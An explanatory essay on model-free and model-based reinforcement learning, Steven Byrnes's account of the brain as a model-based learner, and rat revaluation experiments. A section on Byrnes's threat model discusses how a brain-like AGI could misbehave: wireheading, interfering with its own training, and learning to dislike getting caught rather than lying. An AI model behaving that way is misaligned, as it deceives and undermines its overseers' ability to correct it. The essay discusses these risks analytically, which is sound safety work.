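# Model-based reinforcement learning in proposals for brain-like AGI, and how it differs from model-free learning

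## Model-free and model-based learning, with a small example

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a learner uses reward and punishment to work out which behaviour to repeat and which to avoid. The learner may be a program, a robot or, in theories of the brain, an animal or a person. Researchers divide RL methods into model-free and model-based. A model-free learner keeps a running score of how well its actions have turned out and picks the action with the best score. A model-based learner also has a model of the world, which it uses to predict what will happen next and decide what to do. Neuroscientists have borrowed these terms for two ways that animals seem to make decisions. Some people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, to work on the same principles as the brain, and some of them describe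 the brain itself as a model-based reinforcement learner.

### States, rewards and values

RL theory divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in some *state* (its situation, as far as it can sense it), takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to the next state. The reward is a single number, negative for punishment, and the rule that determines it is the *reward function*. In an animal, innate drives serve as the reward function, making pain bad and food good when the animal is hungry. A *policy* is whatever chooses the actions. It can be as simple as a table with one action per state, or it can involve a long calculation.

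Rewards often come late. A chess program may receive a reward of 1 for a win and nothing for any of the forty moves before it, even though some of those moves won the game. So the agent needs a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. An empty corridor gives no reward itself, but it has a high value if it leads to a treasure.

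Most versions of the theory give later rewards less weight, using a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, while near 1 rewards many steps away still carry substantial weight. Discounting also keeps the sums finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

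Everything so far applies to both kinds of agent. A *world model* is an optional component that predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from a state and an action. *Planning*, or search, means using such a model to work out the consequences of actions without taking them, and using those consequences to choose or improve behaviour.

### The two equations

The values of neighbouring states have to fit together, and the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, spells out how. For an agent that will act as well as possible from now on, it reads:

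$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s',r}p(s',r\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

The current state is $s$, the action is $a$, the reward that follows is $r$, the next state is $s'$, and $a'$ is any action available there. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The term $p(s',r\mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking $a$ in $s$ leads to $s'$ and $r$, and the sum averages over all possible next states and rewards. The value of an action is therefore the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over these outcomes.

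An agent with a good estimate of $p$ can in principle solve the equation at its desk, so to speak, and that estimate is just what a world model provides. But there is a way to get the values without $p$. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989 under the name Q-learning. After every real step, the agent makes one small correction:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

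The symbols are the same, except that $r$ and $s'$ are now the reward and state that actually followed, and $Q$ without the star is the agent's current estimate. The bracket contains the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Correcting an estimate by this gap is called *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, and the gap is called the TD error, or reward prediction error. The learning rate α (alpha) sets what fraction of the gap the agent closes with each update. The formula no longer includes the probabilities because more likely outcomes occur more often, and so update the estimate more often. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks in a suitable way, the estimates converge on $Q^*$.

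### Two rooms

An agent at a starting point has two actions. Left leads to a room where it collects a reward of 10, and Right leads to a room where it collects 6. The trial then ends. The move itself gives no reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the Bellman equation gives Left a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and Right a value of 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

A Q-learner with α at 0.1 and all its estimates at zero learns these values slowly. On its first trip Left, the move gives no reward and leads to a room whose estimate is still 0, so the value of Left stays at 0 while the room's value rises from 0 to 1. The value of Left rises to 0.09 on the second trip and to about 0.25 on the third. Information about the reward moves back only one step per visit, and the agent needs dozens of trips before its estimates come close to 9 and 5.4. A model-based agent could calculate both values after one visit to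 each room, provided that the rewards are always the same, because it would then have a complete model of this small world.

Now the payoff in the left room falls to 0. An experimenter repeatedly places the agent directly in the left room, without the agent choosing Left, until it values the room at 0. Changing how good an outcome is to see whether behaviour changes too is called *revaluation*. The experimenter then returns the agent to the starting point.

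The model-based agent recalculates the value of each action. Left leads to the left room, which is now worth 0, so Left is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0. Right is still worth 5.4, so the agent chooses Right on the first trial.

The Q-learner goes Left. It too values the left room at 0, so the two agents have the same information about the room. But its choice at the starting point depends on two stored numbers, 9 and 5.4, and nothing has happened to either of them. Only when it walks Left again does it get a prediction error to learn from: 9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9) = 8.1. Each further trip takes off another tenth. If the agent always picks the higher number, the trials run like this:

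| Trial after the change | Stored value of Left | Stored value of Right | Choice | Left after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.4 | Left | 8.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 5.4 | Left | 7.29 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 5.4 | Left | 6.56 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 5.4 | Left | 5.90 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 5.4 | Left | 5.31 |
| 6 | 5.31 | 5.4 | Right | 5.31 |

A higher learning rate shortens the delay. At α = 0.5, a single disappointing trip lowers the estimate for Left to 4.5 and the agent switches on the second trial, though its estimates also fluctuate more when payoffs are noisy. The agent still goes Left on the first trial at any learning rate, so the first choice after a revaluation is the one that distinguishes model-free from model-based learning.

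A cleverer programmer couldn't make the Q-learner correct its old value when the news about the room comes in. Drummond and Niv explain why in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, an introduction for biologists. A stored value is a single sum of expected future rewards, and the agent keeps no record of what went into it, so it can't pick out the part that has become false. Their everyday example is the drive home. Someone who plans with a mental map can change the route on hearing that a road is blocked, whereas stored values change only after the driver has run into the block.

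Psychologists ran a version of the two-room experiment on rats well before anyone described it in these terms. In the version that Drummond and Niv describe, rats first learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then put the rats off the food, for instance by injecting them after a meal with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Finally, the rats get the lever back, but pressing it delivers nothing, so they cannot relearn from the outcome. After moderate training, such as four daily sessions, rats press much less than before, but after long training, such as fifteen sessions, they keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists call the first pattern goal-directed and the second a habit. These patterns fit the model-based and model-free agents well, but an immediate change in behaviour shows only that a rat is sensitive to the food's new value. Planning is one way to get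 that sensitivity, and others need less computation, such as the successor representation, which stores where each action tends to lead.

### What each method costs

The two-room example favors the planner because its world is only two steps deep. With two actions available at every step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions and more than a million sequences of twenty. If the outcome of each action also depends on chance, the planner has even more possibilities to consider. The Q-learner only has to compare two numbers to choose an action, however many steps lie ahead.

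Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, distinguish efficient use of experience from efficient computation. Model-based learning needs only a few observations to build a usable model, but prediction then requires a heavy search through the tree of possibilities. Model-free learning uses experience inefficiently because it corrects estimates using other estimates that are themselves wrong at the start (in the two rooms, the agent learned nothing about Left from its first trip Left). However, its values are ready when the agent needs them. Dayan and Berridge think this difference is a good reason for one brain to have both kinds of learning.

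Drummond and Niv report a proposal by the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues for how such a brain would choose between the two systems. Each system estimates how uncertain its own values are, and the more certain one determines the decision. Stored values become more certain with repetition, while a forecast becomes less certain with each added step. That would explain why long training turns the rats' lever-pressing into a habit.

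The other weakness of planning is that the model may be wrong, which makes forecasts less certain the further ahead they go. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-step forecast entirely right about 60% of the time and a twenty-step forecast about 36% of the time. A model-free agent doesn't have this problem, because its values come from what actually happened.

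Some errors also last longer than others. If the model predicts a reward of 20 in the right room when the actual reward is 6, the agent goes there, receives 6 and corrects the model. An underestimate can last indefinitely. If the right room's reward rises to 20 but the model still predicts 6, and the left room still gives 10, the agent calculates 9 for Left and 5.4 for Right. It goes Left and never sees anything that contradicts the model. More planning with the same model gives the same answer. The agent can discover the mistake only by exploring, which means trying an action that looks worse to see what happens. A Q-learner with an outdated value of 5.4 for Right is stuck in the same way, so having a model doesn't solve this problem by itself.

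### Where the two kinds overlap

In the usual textbook definition, model-based methods solve RL problems using a model and planning, while model-free methods learn purely by trial and error. Planning here means any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy.

Nothing in this definition reserves value functions for the model-free side, and most model-based agents learn one too. The size of the tree forces them to. An agent that cannot search to the end of the game can search a few steps and then fall back on a stored estimate of how good the resulting position is. For an imagined path of $k$ steps, the calculation is

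$$r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^kV(s_k)$$

where $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the predicted rewards along the path and $V(s_k)$ is the stored value of the state where it stops. Chess experts report something similar, according to Drummond and Niv: in the middle of a game they rarely look many moves ahead and rely on a trained sense of which positions are good, but near the end they work through all the relevant lines.

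An agent like this adapts quickly only to changes that its search can reach. Suppose the treasure is ten steps down a corridor and the agent looks three steps ahead. If the treasure disappears and the agent learns this while next to the empty chest, a search from the start of the corridor still ends at a stored value learned when the treasure was there. The agent therefore heads down the corridor, failing the revaluation test much as the Q-learner did, even though it has a model and plans with it.

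The label "model-based" leaves a lot open, so it helps to ask separately whether an agent has a model, how it got the model, and what it uses the model for.

Having a model can be a matter of degree. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program might store a value for every board and pick the move that produces the highest-valued one. To do this, it must predict the board each move will produce, so it has a model of its own moves, but it has no model of its opponent.

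A programmer can write the model in, as with the rules of chess, or the agent can learn it. Learning a model does not require reward, because the agent can use what happens next to correct its predictions. By contrast, if a Q-learner's values all start at zero and it explores a building without rewards, they stay at zero.

Definitions differ on the third question. Drummond and Niv describe an agent that simulates the consequences of its options when it has to decide. Hester and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, define model-based methods as those that update the value function from a model of the domain, whereas model-free methods update it directly from experience. An agent that fits this definition doesn't have to look ahead when it acts. It can learn beforehand from trials simulated with the model, treating them as if they were real, as in an early design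 called Dyna.

In the two-room example, with α at 0.1, the rehearsing agent has to imagine going Left five times before Left's stored value drops from 9 to 5.31, below the value of Right. If it has time for only three imagined trips before its next real choice, it still goes Left. Model-based learning in the broad sense includes both choosing actions with a model and using a model to train a policy or value function. An agent that contains a predictor but uses it for neither is not model-based in this sense.

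In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts on neuroscience and AI safety, Steven Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean AGI that learns and thinks on principles similar to those of the human brain. He holds that the brain runs a variation on model-based RL that nobody has yet invented. He uses the vocabulary of model-based RL because, according to his post *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, the safety-relevant features of such an AGI would have much in common with actor-critic model-based RL, in which one part of the agent (the actor) chooses what to do and another (the critic) learns to estimate value. The vocabulary also helps him identify a possible source of danger in the reward function, which future programmers would have to write and which no one yet knows how to write safely.

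## Steven Byrnes's account of the brain as a model-based reinforcement learner

Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, had described the brain as a model-based RL system for years before he added a definition of the term to the sixth post of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in June 2026. He writes that he uses it in "a very minimal and literal sense". People have a model, because they can predict that jumping in the lake will get them wet. They also do reinforcement learning, in the sense psychologists had in mind long before AI researchers took up the idea. A child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again. This is an example of Edward Thorndike's 1898 law of effect, which holds that animals repeat what turned out well and avoid what turned out badly. The model and the learning work together, since the child comes to think of touching the stove as bad and uses the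 model to avoid it.

Byrnes also describes model-based RL as maximizing an objective "via a combination of RL and search". RL turns innate drives into explicit desires, so that hunger becomes a wish to go to McDonald's for lunch. Search turns that desire into movements, such as walking to the bus. He compares this to an ordinary AI system in which TD learning carries information from the reward function to the value function, and planning carries it from the value function to particular actions. He thinks the boundary between RL and search is much less clear in a brain.

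Byrnes says that the brain clearly does model-based RL in this sense. His account of how the brain does it is contestable, though, and he offers it as his current belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

### Learned and innate parts

Byrnes starts by dividing the brain according to whether a part "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, he puts more than 90% of the human brain by volume in what he calls the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome builds its circuits more or less directly, and they contain the innate drives.

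Byrnes likens these circuits to the dull rules in tax software, such as one that attaches a certain form if the company is in Texas. One rule in the brain produces goosebumps when the animal is cold. Another responds to undernourishment by producing a feeling of hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility and growth. A squirrel and a person can have broadly similar learning algorithms and still behave very differently, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn and the person's rewards high social status, among other things.

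The division creates a difficulty because the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent learned concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce. An innate circuit for hunger therefore can't directly recognize or judge a plan to visit a restaurant. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors translate any thought into a fixed list of scores that the innate circuits can use.

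### How the brain settles on a thought

The first part of the decision loop is the *Thought Generator*, which corresponds roughly to the cortex and combines the actor with the world model. It settles on a "thought", Byrnes's term for whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, such as making a plan, recalling a memory or whistling a tune.

Predictive learning and RL both shape the thought. Predictive learning, which corrects the model whenever its predictions don't match sensory input, limits what a person can think. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston can't believe that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar, though they can imagine it, which is a different thought. No one can picture a static spinning spherical octagon, because the concepts contradict each other. RL determines which of the many remaining possible thoughts comes up, so Byrnes describes a thought as a combination of constraints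 and choices.

Next, the *Thought Assessors* score the thought. These are perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors, mostly in the striatum and neighbouring structures. Each learns to forecast one signal of the Steering Subsystem, such as a sweet taste, a release of the stress hormone cortisol, or crying. They can use anything active in the Thought Generator as evidence, including imagined things. For example, if one predictor has learned to predict crying from the idea of kittens shivering in cold rain, a person can bring on tears by picturing the kittens.

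One Thought Assessor, the critic, forecasts *valence*, the brain's overall signal of whether the present thought is good or bad. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes estimates that it may occupy 20% of the extended striatum in rodents, while each of the other Thought Assessors occupies a tiny fraction of one percent. The "multi-dimensional value function" that he attributes to brain-like AGI in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* is the full set of Thought Assessor scores.

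The Steering Subsystem combines the scores with its own information about pain, hunger, tastes or the sight of a slithering snake, then issues the actual valence, along with hormones and reflexes. If the valence is strongly positive, the thought grows stronger, stays, and can start to move muscles and call up further thoughts. If it is strongly negative, the thought disappears and the Thought Generator produces another. Meanwhile, both learned parts adjust, as the Thought Assessors get better at predicting the signals that followed and the Thought Generator becomes more likely to produce thoughts with positive valence.

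Much of the planning in this account comes from repeating the loop. Someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café instead, and the brain keeps whichever thought has the higher valence. Byrnes argues that the brain has to consider the two plans one at a time, because each is a pattern of activity across practically the whole cortex and both patterns need the same neurons. He compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that can settle into any one of several stored patterns but not two at once.

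Byrnes illustrates comparison in sequence with an invented fish swimming home to its cave. At a gap in the kelp, the fish stops thinking of going left to the cave and thinks of turning right toward a reef where it often feeds. If the new thought has lower valence, the old one returns after perhaps a quarter of a second, and the fish swims on with at most a slight twitch to the right. Byrnes treats this kind of comparison as common to all vertebrates and cites recordings from rats at a fork in a maze as support. He suggests that it evolved from something like the way bacteria swim. A bacterium moves in a straight line with occasional random turns, and it turns less often while conditions are improving, so on average it ends up somewhere better.

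A reader asked how several half-formed urges could compete to become the next thought if the cortex holds only one thought at a time. Byrnes answered that weak activity can start in a small patch of cortex while the main pattern continues, and may then take about a tenth of a second to spread and displace that pattern. He therefore allows some parallel competition, but doesn't think it gets far before one pattern takes over.

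The brain searches in a looser sense than the planner in the two rooms, which calculated both values exactly and took the larger. The brain evaluates imagined options before acting, but nothing in the loop ensures that it ever imagines the best one.

### Deferring and overriding

Suppose someone downstairs is cold and thinks of fetching a sweater from upstairs. The walk takes thirty seconds, and the person keeps going even though the innate circuits have no evidence yet that anything good is happening, because no warmth has reached the skin. Byrnes proposes that during the walk the Steering Subsystem is in *defer-to-predictor mode*, in which it copies the critic's prediction and issues it as the actual valence. Once the sweater is on, the innate circuits detect the warmth and set the valence themselves, which is *override mode*. He doubts that real brains switch cleanly between the two modes,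 and expects something more like a weighted average.

The critic learns in both modes. During an override, the innate circuits supply the correct value and the critic adjusts its prediction toward it, as in supervised learning. While the Steering Subsystem defers to the critic, each prediction becomes the target for the one just before it, which is TD learning. With enough experience, the critic's output comes to match the value of the next override, even when that override is far in the future.

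The Steering Subsystem can also use the other Thought Assessors to override the critic. Byrnes interprets an experiment with salt-deprived rats as an example, in which a forecast of a salty taste led the Steering Subsystem to reject a bad guess from the critic.

Other predictors work in the same way, and Byrnes gives an example from the psychotherapist David Burns. As a teenager, Burns was afraid of heights, and his drama teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished for good. On Byrnes's account, a fear predictor kept firing because nothing about the situation changed, and the Steering Subsystem kept deferring to it. Eventually an innate circuit overrode the prediction, and the resulting error retrained the predictor. The story fits the mechanism, but it is a single anecdote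 that Byrnes explained after the fact.

TD learning seems too slow to explain how people plan. In the two rooms, information about the reward moved back one step per visit. If a step in the brain lasts 0.3 seconds, a holiday a month away is about ten million steps ahead, so a person would need to take about ten million holidays before the value reached the present. Byrnes replies that concepts in the world model can stay active for much longer than 0.3 seconds. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active when someone boards the bus to the restaurant and is still active at the first bite. Once the predictor has linked that idea to food, which may take only one meal, the link applies on the bus as well. The model therefore helps even when the person isn't looking ahead, because it gives the critic longer-lasting ideas to attach value to.

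### From a plan to a habit

In the discussion under *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Byrnes gives the example of putting on his shoes because he imagines eating candy ten minutes later. Putting on shoes has no appeal for him, but the whole thought of shoes, shop and candy has positive valence because of the candy, and his world model connects the shoes to it. After many trips, he puts on his shoes because his brain has stored the expectation that something good follows, whether or not he pictures the candy.

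He gives no numbers, but the TD rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the thought of eating candy has a value of 8 and the bare thought of walking to the shop has a value of 0. On each trip the person's mind wanders, so that the bare thought comes up just before the thought of candy. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the first trip raises the value of the bare thought to 0.8. After ten trips it is about 5.2, and after twenty about 7.0. By then the person finds the walk attractive even when not thinking of candy.

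Now the person hears that the shop has stopped selling candy. The thought of walking there *to get candy* loses its appeal at once, because the model no longer predicts candy. The bare thought of walking to the shop still has a value of 7.0, so if it comes up by itself, the person may set off before remembering. Byrnes explains the overtrained rats in the same way, saying that they think about pressing the lever without thinking about the food. Many cases fall between these two, such as planning several steps ahead to reach a situation that is attractive only because of its stored value.

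Neuroscientists commonly call the habit model-free, as Dayan and Berridge do. Byrnes disagrees in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, arguing that the idea of going to the store for candy and the idea of biting one's nails right now are both patterns of activity in the same world model, which can represent the distant future, the present action, or both together. He therefore counts all voluntary behaviour as model-based, where voluntary means that the action happens if and only if the idea of doing it has positive valence. By this definition talking is voluntary and crying is not, though people can bring on crying indirectly, as in the kittens example.

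The two sides agree about what the overtrained rat does, but Dayan and Berridge classify behaviour by whether a prediction of the outcome enters into the choice, which it doesn't in a habit, while Byrnes goes by the machinery that produced it. If he is right about the machinery, a habit is a plan with the ending left out, and no separate, more primitive controller is needed to carry it out. But his evidence is indirect. He says that some of the cortex surely learns a predictive model and that, since the cortex is fairly uniform, one should presume that all of it does. Even if that is true, the person walking to the empty shop has failed the revaluation test, just like the Q-learner. On the definitions in the previous section, the choice is model-free because it relies on a stored value, whatever produced the thought.

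Byrnes also objects that the usual labels group together things he would distinguish. In the literature, an innate rule that makes the prospect of salt attractive to a salt-deprived animal can count as "model-based" because it produces a sensible response to a new situation. Byrnes reserves the word *model* for the cortex's learned predictions, and says that the innate rule makes predictions only in a metaphorical sense.

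### Departures from the textbook

Byrnes thinks the brain probably doesn't count as "RL", "model-based" or "actor-critic" if those terms refer only to the frameworks in today's textbooks. Textbooks often assume a Markov decision process, in which rewards depend only on the state of the world and the agent's action. In the brain, reward also depends on what the animal is thinking. The same person can like or dislike golf depending on how they think about it. Someone lying in bed can remember a joke and laugh, and the laughter is pleasant although nothing outside their head has changed. Counting thoughts as part of the state would preserve the textbook assumption, but the agent could then change its own reward just by thinking, unlike an Atari program that collects points from a game.

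Textbooks also treat reward and value as separate quantities, but valence mixes the two. During an override, valence resembles a reward because it depends on something that has just happened. While the Steering Subsystem defers, valence resembles a value because it reflects what the critic expects. In 2024 Byrnes relabeled this signal in his diagrams from "ground-truth value, a.k.a. reward" to "actual valence" because he expected the word "reward" to confuse readers.

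The critic's forecasts also reach much further ahead than the forecasts of bodily reactions, which fade within seconds or after a few intermediate steps. Byrnes's example is someone whose crush has agreed to a date on condition that they first find a proper job. Two months later, the prospect still motivates them to spell-check a cover letter, but doing so doesn't make their heart race. A single discount factor γ for all predictions couldn't produce this difference.

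Finally, the brain sometimes has to skip an update. A student doing homework wonders whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation, and 0.2 seconds later a phone alarm goes off for an appointment. Ordinary TD learning would move the value of the square-root idea toward that of the new thought, though the alarm has no bearing on the algebra. Byrnes proposes that the learning rate drops to zero at such moments and calls the result "TD learning with sporadic power outages".

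### Demski, Shah and the 2021 threat model

*My AGI Threat Model* applies an earlier version of this picture to machines. It describes an AGI with a learned world model, value function and planner, and a reward function that programmers write. Byrnes thought this design likely because it extends existing programs such as MuZero, and because he believes human intelligence works in roughly the same way.

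Rohin Shah summarized the post for his Alignment Newsletter. He disagreed with some details but thought the scenario was a good one to think about, because it gave a relatively concrete picture of the AGI and a plausible story of how it would cause trouble. He distinguished what alignment researchers call the outer problem, that the reward function may not capture what the designer intended, from the inner problem, that the value function may not represent the agent's expected long-run reward.

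Byrnes had described the inner problem more loosely, writing that the value function would differ from the reward function because the two take different inputs. A person can enjoy a pattern of sensations they have never conceived of, but can't want it in advance, because the value function applies only to concepts in the world model. Conversely, people can like the idea that the universe is infinite, which no simple reward function could evaluate.

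Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that nobody wants the value function to equal the reward function. For example, an agent rewarded for being high up gets a high reward near the top of a slide, but the value there is low because the agent will soon be at the bottom. In RL theory, a correct value function is one that solves the Bellman equation for the given reward function and world model. Byrnes replied that he had been thinking of a planner that imagines whole futures and scores each one, in which case the score should match the reward. Demski answered that the two still differ. For a trip to the candy store, the reward function gives a series of numbers, with a high one at the moment of eating, while the value function gives a single total, which should also include the slump afterward. Byrnes conceded the point and changed his text to compare the value function with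 the *sum* of the rewards.

Byrnes and Demski also disagreed about whether the agent should have to learn what its reward function will do. Demski thought this risked wireheading, in which an agent pursues the reward signal itself instead of what the signal was meant to encourage, and he wanted the agent to have direct access to the function. Byrnes answered that in his design the current value function judges plans, and the reward function only edits the value function from time to time, after something good or bad has happened. Such an agent could end up wanting the signal but doesn't have to, just as some people are hedonists and others aren't. Demski found this reasonable but still found it hard to see what evidence one could give an agent to rule out the wireheading interpretation.

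Demski's correction gives a standard for a good value function, but Byrnes lists several ways an agent may fail to meet it. The learning algorithm may credit the wrong cause. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but she was coming down with the flu. An old goal may also become unclear when the agent's picture of the world changes. For example, "Do what I want" becomes ambiguous once the AGI realizes that the person giving the orders has contradictory wants. And an agent that understands its own motivation may interfere with its own training, as people do when they leave their phone across the room to avoid the temptation to check Facebook.

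Byrnes assumes that the system will go on learning after its makers have tested and released it, which would make these failures more dangerous. He argues that an AGI that picks up a new idea in conversation must be able to keep it and learn when it is worth using. The AGI also has to pass value down from goals to subgoals. If it wants a better microscope and realizes that a smaller laser would make one possible, it has to start valuing smaller lasers.

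Demski thought this assumption implausible. Research at the time was moving toward massive training before release, and because of the language model GPT-3, many people believed that a system trained on enough variety learns how to learn without further changes to its parameters. He expected that better architectures could handle much of the rest. Byrnes acknowledged that many reasonable people agreed with Demski, but kept his own view. Another reader suggested that frequent updates and re-releases would have much the same effect in the medium term, even without learning on the job. If so, the danger doesn't depend entirely on who was right. Fixed parameters would at least give testers something that stays the same between releases, although the system's behaviour could still change with what it learns in use.

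### Objections from neuroscience

Some neuroscientists deny that the brain does RL. Byrnes recounts an argument with one of them, Eli Sennesh, but cautions that Sennesh may not endorse his summary. In Byrnes's telling, Sennesh disliked the term "RL" because it suggests that reward is part of the environment and that the brain maximizes an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards.

Byrnes accepts much of this. His own account makes reward internal, and he doesn't think the brain discounts the way AI systems do. He keeps the term "reinforcement learning" because psychologists spoke of reinforcement before AI researchers did, and because he thinks that if someone published a brain-like algorithm tomorrow, everybody in AI would call it RL and use it on RL problems. He says he should probably use "the brain's Bellman-solving system" instead when talking with Sennesh. Much of their dispute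 is about the word, but Byrnes adds that there are probably dozens of other schools of thought with their own complaints, so his exchange with Sennesh doesn't settle the matter.

The claim that most of the brain learns from scratch is more substantive. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces a revised edition of the series, Byrnes gives a "caricatured roundup" of where people stand on it. He expects support from Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George, and computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, who has explicitly endorsed a cortex that learns from scratch. He finds the closest match to his own view in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". Its writer had proposed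 in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialized cost functions for training different parts of the cortex.

On the other side Byrnes places most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution supplied the mind with specialized modules. He adds Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thinking as probabilistic programs. He also disagrees with researchers who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex resembles a neural network that evolution has already trained, so that it can do useful things from the start. (These are his guesses about how they would respond, and not their replies to him.)

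*Two subsystems* argues that if the visual cortex learns from scratch, the brainstem needs its own visual system. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, since the shape may be a bird. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will respond to such a shape, so it can't connect them to the escape circuit. The brainstem does have its own visual system, the superior colliculus. Taste also has two such systems, and in fruit flies, smells go both to a structure that learns and to another that Byrnes regards as innate.

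Because this reasoning assumes the hypothesis, it can't prove it, but it explains why brains process the same information twice. It also weakens one kind of evidence for innate knowledge in the cortex. For example, newborns attend to faces, but Byrnes attributes this to the brainstem. A defender of innate modules could accept all this and still hold that the cortex begins life with some structure suited to objects, people or language.

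A cortex with built-in knowledge could still predict, learn from results and plan, so it would still fit the definition of model-based RL. Byrnes's account of the loop would need more revision, because the Thought Assessors exist to connect innate circuits to concepts that the genome couldn't anticipate. If evolution had built in a concept such as a friend in distress, it could have attached a reward to it directly, and copying human kindness into a machine would mean copying that concept too.

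### What the definition excludes

The brain easily satisfies this definition, but some systems don't. The Q-learner in the two rooms learns from reward but has no model. A system that only learns to predict has a model but no reward, and in the discussion of *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, a language model trained only this way is not counted as a model-based RL agent. A chess program with handwritten rules and a handwritten scoring formula plans but doesn't learn.

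Byrnes quotes an account of an experiment by Horridge on decapitated cockroaches and locusts. Horridge wired two legs together so that both received a shock whenever the first leg extended far enough to touch a saline solution. The second leg's position had no effect on the shocks, so it had nothing useful to learn. When the legs were tested separately afterward, the first flexed to avoid the shock significantly more often than the second. This is reinforcement learning in the broad psychological sense, and it took place without a brain. Nothing in the result suggests that the leg predicts or plans, so the learning wouldn't count as model-based.

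The definition is much less useful for choosing between theories of the brain, because Byrnes's single loop and the two-system proposal by Daw and colleagues both satisfy it. In both, the brain has a model, learns from results and uses what it has learned to plan. Byrnes also counts all voluntary actions as model-based, so the definition doesn't distinguish the rats that stopped pressing the lever from the rats that kept pressing it.

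Testing Byrnes's account requires testing the loop, which he admits is hard. He writes in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* that even someone who accepts his framework often can't tell which part of it produced a given revaluation result. He expects to learn more by tracing which neurons connect to which, and by seeing what animals do when researchers stimulate or destroy particular groups of neurons.

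The definition matters to Byrnes because programmers would have to write the reward function. The one evolution gave humans includes hunger, pain and the social drives that he thinks underlie love, guilt and a sense of justice. Programmers who want a capable system will probably have to include something like curiosity, at least early in training, but they could leave out the social drives and still get intelligence. He expects them to leave those out by default and to add drives no animal has, such as a drive to raise a company's bank balance or invent a better solar cell. Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that kindness won't appear by itself, since MuZero with a reward of zero at every step would act at random forever. Even a sensible reward function wouldn't guarantee sensible desires, because the AGI learns its desires by attaching value to its own concepts,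 and more than one concept may fit the same rewards. If a programmer punishes lying, for example, the AGI may learn to dislike either lying or getting caught. Byrnes would like to give the AGI a drive to do whatever its human supervisor wants, but no one knows how to write that drive into a reward function.

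## The Dead Sea salt experiment and three explanations of it

The rats that stopped pressing a lever after lithium chloride injections had felt ill after eating the food, so they had some experience of its new value. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed the value of an outcome without letting their rats experience the change, and the rats still adapted. Researchers disagree about whether this required a model, partly because they disagree about what counts as a model.

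### What the rats did

Robinson and Berridge trained twelve rats. From time to time a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The solution was 9% salt, which is about three times as salty as seawater and close to the saltiness of the Dead Sea, and rats find it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, signaled a squirt of sugar water, and nothing followed a third lever. Pressing the levers had no effect. Psychologists call this arrangement *Pavlovian*, because the outcome follows the signal whatever the animal does. In an *instrumental* arrangement, such as pressing a lever for food, the outcome depends on the animal's action.

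The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency. Laboratory feed contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state.

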